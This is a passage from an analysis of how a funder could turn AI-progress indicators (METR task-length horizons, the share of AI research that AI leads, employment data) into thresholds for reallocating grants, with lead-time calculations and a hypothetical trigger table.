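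The funder also has to decide how much an indicator's reading should change their probability of TAI. Suppose they give TAI a 15% chance of arriving by some date and would act at 25%. To raise the estimate that far, a reading has to be at least 1.9 times as likely if TAI will arrive by then as if it won't. A new benchmark record will rarely meet that standard, because records are common whether TAI is near or far.

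### Subtracting the lead time

A funder who waits until an indicator reaches its critical level will act too late. If it takes 24 months to scale up a programme and AI's time horizon keeps doubling every four months, the horizon doubles six times in that period and grows 64-fold. The threshold for action then has to be 64 times below the critical level. At the older pace of seven months per doubling, it has to be about 11 times below. The general formula is:

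threshold = critical level / 2^(lead time / doubling time)

The table applies this to a critical level of 2,000 hours, or a working year.

| Lead time | Threshold if the horizon doubles every 4 months | Threshold if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 707 hours | 1,104 hours |
| 12 months | 250 hours | 610 hours |
| 24 months | 31 hours | 186 hours |
| 36 months | 4 hours | 57 hours |

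In November 2026, the best models could complete tasks of about 40 hours. A funder with a 24-month lead time should therefore already have started if the faster pace continues, but has more than a year left if the doubling time returns to seven months. The Thames planners' method, which moves the decision earlier to allow for uncertainty, favours starting now.

Publication delays add to the lead time. METR's finding that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold came out almost four months after the models did. At the faster pace, adding four months to the lead time halves every threshold in the table.

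If the funder can cut the lead time from 24 months to 12, the threshold rises from 31 hours to 250, and they gain a year to learn more before committing the money. They could do this by vetting organisations, agreeing draft contracts and paying a few key people in advance, much as CERF prepared its letters. Shortening the lead time may be worth more than improving the forecast. If the funder can't shorten it, the indicator may have passed the threshold long ago, in which case they have to decide today, without a trigger.

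### Which signals are reliable enough?

Sarma and colleagues rate six signals by how consistent and independent they are, not by how well they predict a date. The last column adds how a funder could use each signal.

| Signal | RAND's rating | Possible use in a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | High | A slowdown should lengthen a timeline, but more computing power doesn't guarantee new abilities |
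| Capital investment | High | A change should prompt the funder to find its cause |
| Forecasts moving earlier | High | A reason to review the plan, but not to move money automatically |
| Scaling laws continuing to hold | Medium | A clear break matters more than another confirmation |
| Predictions of a specific date | Low | None |
| Forecasts of economic impact | Low | Better to wait for measured effects |

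The high rating for forecasts moving earlier is generous. Surveys, prediction markets and models have moved in the same direction, but Sarma and colleagues also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. Many forecasters also react to the same results, so a funder who moves money after METR's latest finding and again when forecasters respond to it has counted the same evidence twice.

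None of the six is an ability that AI has shown. Sarma and colleagues give two example triggers based on abilities. They say planners should revise the assumptions behind longer timelines if AI can autonomously complete software projects that take several weeks, or if it has substantially automated more than half of AI research.

AI agents have arguably met the software condition by writing the web browser and the C compiler. But people gave those agents exceptionally precise instructions, and the best models still fail about half of the test tasks that take a person a working week. The condition is met if one success is enough, but not if AI has to succeed on most such projects with ordinary instructions. The wording doesn't specify a success rate or how much help people may give, so two members of a foundation's board could disagree indefinitely about whether the condition has been met.

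On published figures, AI hasn't met the research condition. Anthropic's estimate for August was 26%. If the share keeps rising at its February-to-August rate, it will pass 50% in about February 2027. A funder who defined the condition by code instead would have acted by June, when the share was 80% according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

Either condition is a good reason to review a long timeline now, since one is arguably met and the other may be met within months. But neither is precise enough to justify moving money without further discussion.

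### Rules or judgement?

Sarma and colleagues warn against automatic trip wires because it is hard to specify in advance which abilities will matter, people will dispute how much each one matters when it arrives, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee. They would instead use indicators to structure regular reviews.

The best argument for rules is that donors without them can act too late, as they did in the 2011 famine in Somalia. Forecasters gave 11 months of early warnings, including a warning of famine three months ahead. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues report that donors provided only 47% of the requested money during several months of urgent warnings, then more than 100% within two months of the declaration of famine. By then the situation had worsened so much that the UN nearly doubled its request. Donors had argued about the best strategy and disliked paying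 for something that might not happen, and nobody was clearly responsible for acting.

A foundation's board could easily keep putting off a decision on transformative AI by holding a review after every new result and always finding a reason to wait for the next one. But a strict rule for releasing money can also fail. During the Ebola outbreak in Congo, the only fund that paid out was the one people could release at their discretion.

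Rules are also easier to trust when they can be tested on past events. The Bangladesh team could check its thresholds against more than 30 years of river records, but no funder can test a trigger for TAI this way because TAI has never arrived. This is a reason to make only small moves automatic. When an indicator passes its threshold, preparation money could go out at once, and the larger transfer could follow after 30 days unless the board votes against it and publishes its reasons. The board could then stop a mistake, but it couldn't delay the decision by doing nothing.

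### False alarms

False alarms can also do damage. Forecasters expected a drought in southern Africa during the 1998 El Niño, and farmers planted less. The drought didn't come, and the public blamed the forecast, which many had taken as a certainty. If a foundation closes a good schools programme because of a trigger and AI progress then stalls, its staff and partners may ignore the next trigger.

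*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) shows that if false alarms make people less willing to respond, the best threshold is higher than C/L. Raising it helps most when forecasters are often highly confident of an event. Forecasters may never be that confident about TAI until it is very close, so a funder who raises the threshold a lot may never act. Small, reversible moves are a safer way to limit the damage from false alarms.

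Requiring several indicators to agree also reduces false alarms, but requiring too many can stop the trigger from firing in time. Devex counts seven conditions for the pandemic insurance. If each had an independent 90% chance of being met in time, there would be only a 48% chance of meeting all seven in time. Requiring any two of three indicators works much better. If each indicator independently catches 90% of early arrivals and gives a false alarm 10% of the time, the rule catches 97% of early arrivals and gives a false alarm 3% of the time. Measures of AI progress tend to rise together, so the real gain over a single indicator would be smaller.

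### Gaming and missing data

AI companies have more reason to aim for a high score on a test when many people rely on it. Sarma and colleagues recount that Meta submitted a specially tuned version of a model to a public leaderboard and released a different version. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote them didn't know this. A funder should therefore prefer tests with private questions, run by a group that neither builds the models nor stands to receive the money.

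Indicators can also stop being useful. A threshold of 250 hours is meaningless on METR's January suite, where no task takes a person more than 30 hours. When METR introduces a new suite, the funder should compare the results of models tested on both suites and use them to restate the threshold before looking at the latest result. Otherwise the funder may be tempted to choose a threshold that gives the answer they already wanted.

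Companies may stop publishing a figure or publish only part of it. In August, Anthropic's public statement omitted its private estimate of the speed-up, which was just below two. A funder waiting for the company to announce a doubling would have had no warning, so a threshold of 1.5 would have been safer.

A company has more reason to hide its progress in automating research when that progress is fast, because the details could help competitors. It would therefore be a mistake to treat a missing figure as a sign of slow progress. If a figure is more than six months late, the funder could switch to the substitute source, or extend the last published trend and act on the result. For example, if Anthropic published nothing more on the share of research that Claude leads, extending the trend would mean assuming 51% in February 2027.

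### Budgets that depend on AI shares

Some funders' budgets rise and fall with the value of AI companies. Coefficient Giving's July increase for global health relied on future money from volatile assets. It called the increase a one-off surge, not a new steady state, which leaves it free to cut back without breaking a promise.

Suppose a foundation has $1 billion in AI shares and spends 5% of its wealth each year, or $50 million. It has promised $20 million a year to a schools programme. If the shares lose 60% of their value, its annual budget falls to $20 million, all of which it has already promised to the schools programme.

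Such a crash may also suggest that TAI will arrive later, which makes slow programmes more attractive. The foundation's triggers would then call for more spending on schools just when it could least afford it. For a safety funder, by contrast, a boom in AI shares brings in more money when the work is most urgent.

When making a long commitment, a funder with this problem could sell enough shares to cover it and hold that money in safer assets. It could also set the size of each move as a percentage of its budget, so that it can still afford the moves if the share price falls. The share price shouldn't itself be a trigger, since it can drop for reasons that have little to do with TAI.

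### An illustration

The triggers below are for a hypothetical foundation that spends $100 million a year: $30 million on AI safety, $40 million on fast health programmes and $30 million on slow programmes such as schooling. The thresholds and sums are illustrations, not recommendations. The foundation reviews every trigger in March and September and moves at most $15 million a year.

| Evidence for | Indicator and source | Threshold | Move per year | Move back if |
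|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier arrival | Task length at 50% success, from METR | 250 hours | $5 million from slow programmes to vetted safety projects | The doubling time stays above seven months for a year |
| Earlier arrival | Share of AI research that AI leads, from company reports | 40% at any leading company | $5 million from slow programmes to safety, and no new slow grants longer than five years | The share rises for a year but models improve no faster |
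| Earlier change in the economy | Office employment, from national statistics | A 3% fall in a year without a recession | $5 million from schooling to cash support | Employment recovers |
| Later arrival | Doubling time of task length, from METR | Seven months or more for a year, with hard tasks left in the suite | $5 million from urgent safety projects to training researchers | The doubling time falls below five months for half a year |
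| Later change in the economy | Chip rents and AI revenue, from market data and company accounts | Both fall for two quarters | $5 million from fast health programmes to slow ones | Both return to their earlier peak |

The 250-hour threshold comes from the lead-time table, for a funder who needs 12 months and expects the faster pace. The 40% threshold is RAND's 50% minus about ten points, because Anthropic's share rose by roughly four points a month and the figures are published late. The remaining thresholds are guesses, and a real foundation would have to work out what each move costs and what it would gain.

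On the figures available in early December 2026, the foundation would not move money under any of the five rows. Task length would reach 250 hours in about ten months at the current pace, and the share of research that AI leads could pass 40% around the end of the year. If the foundation's safety projects took 24 months to get running instead of 12, the first threshold would be 31 hours, and the foundation should already have moved that $5 million.
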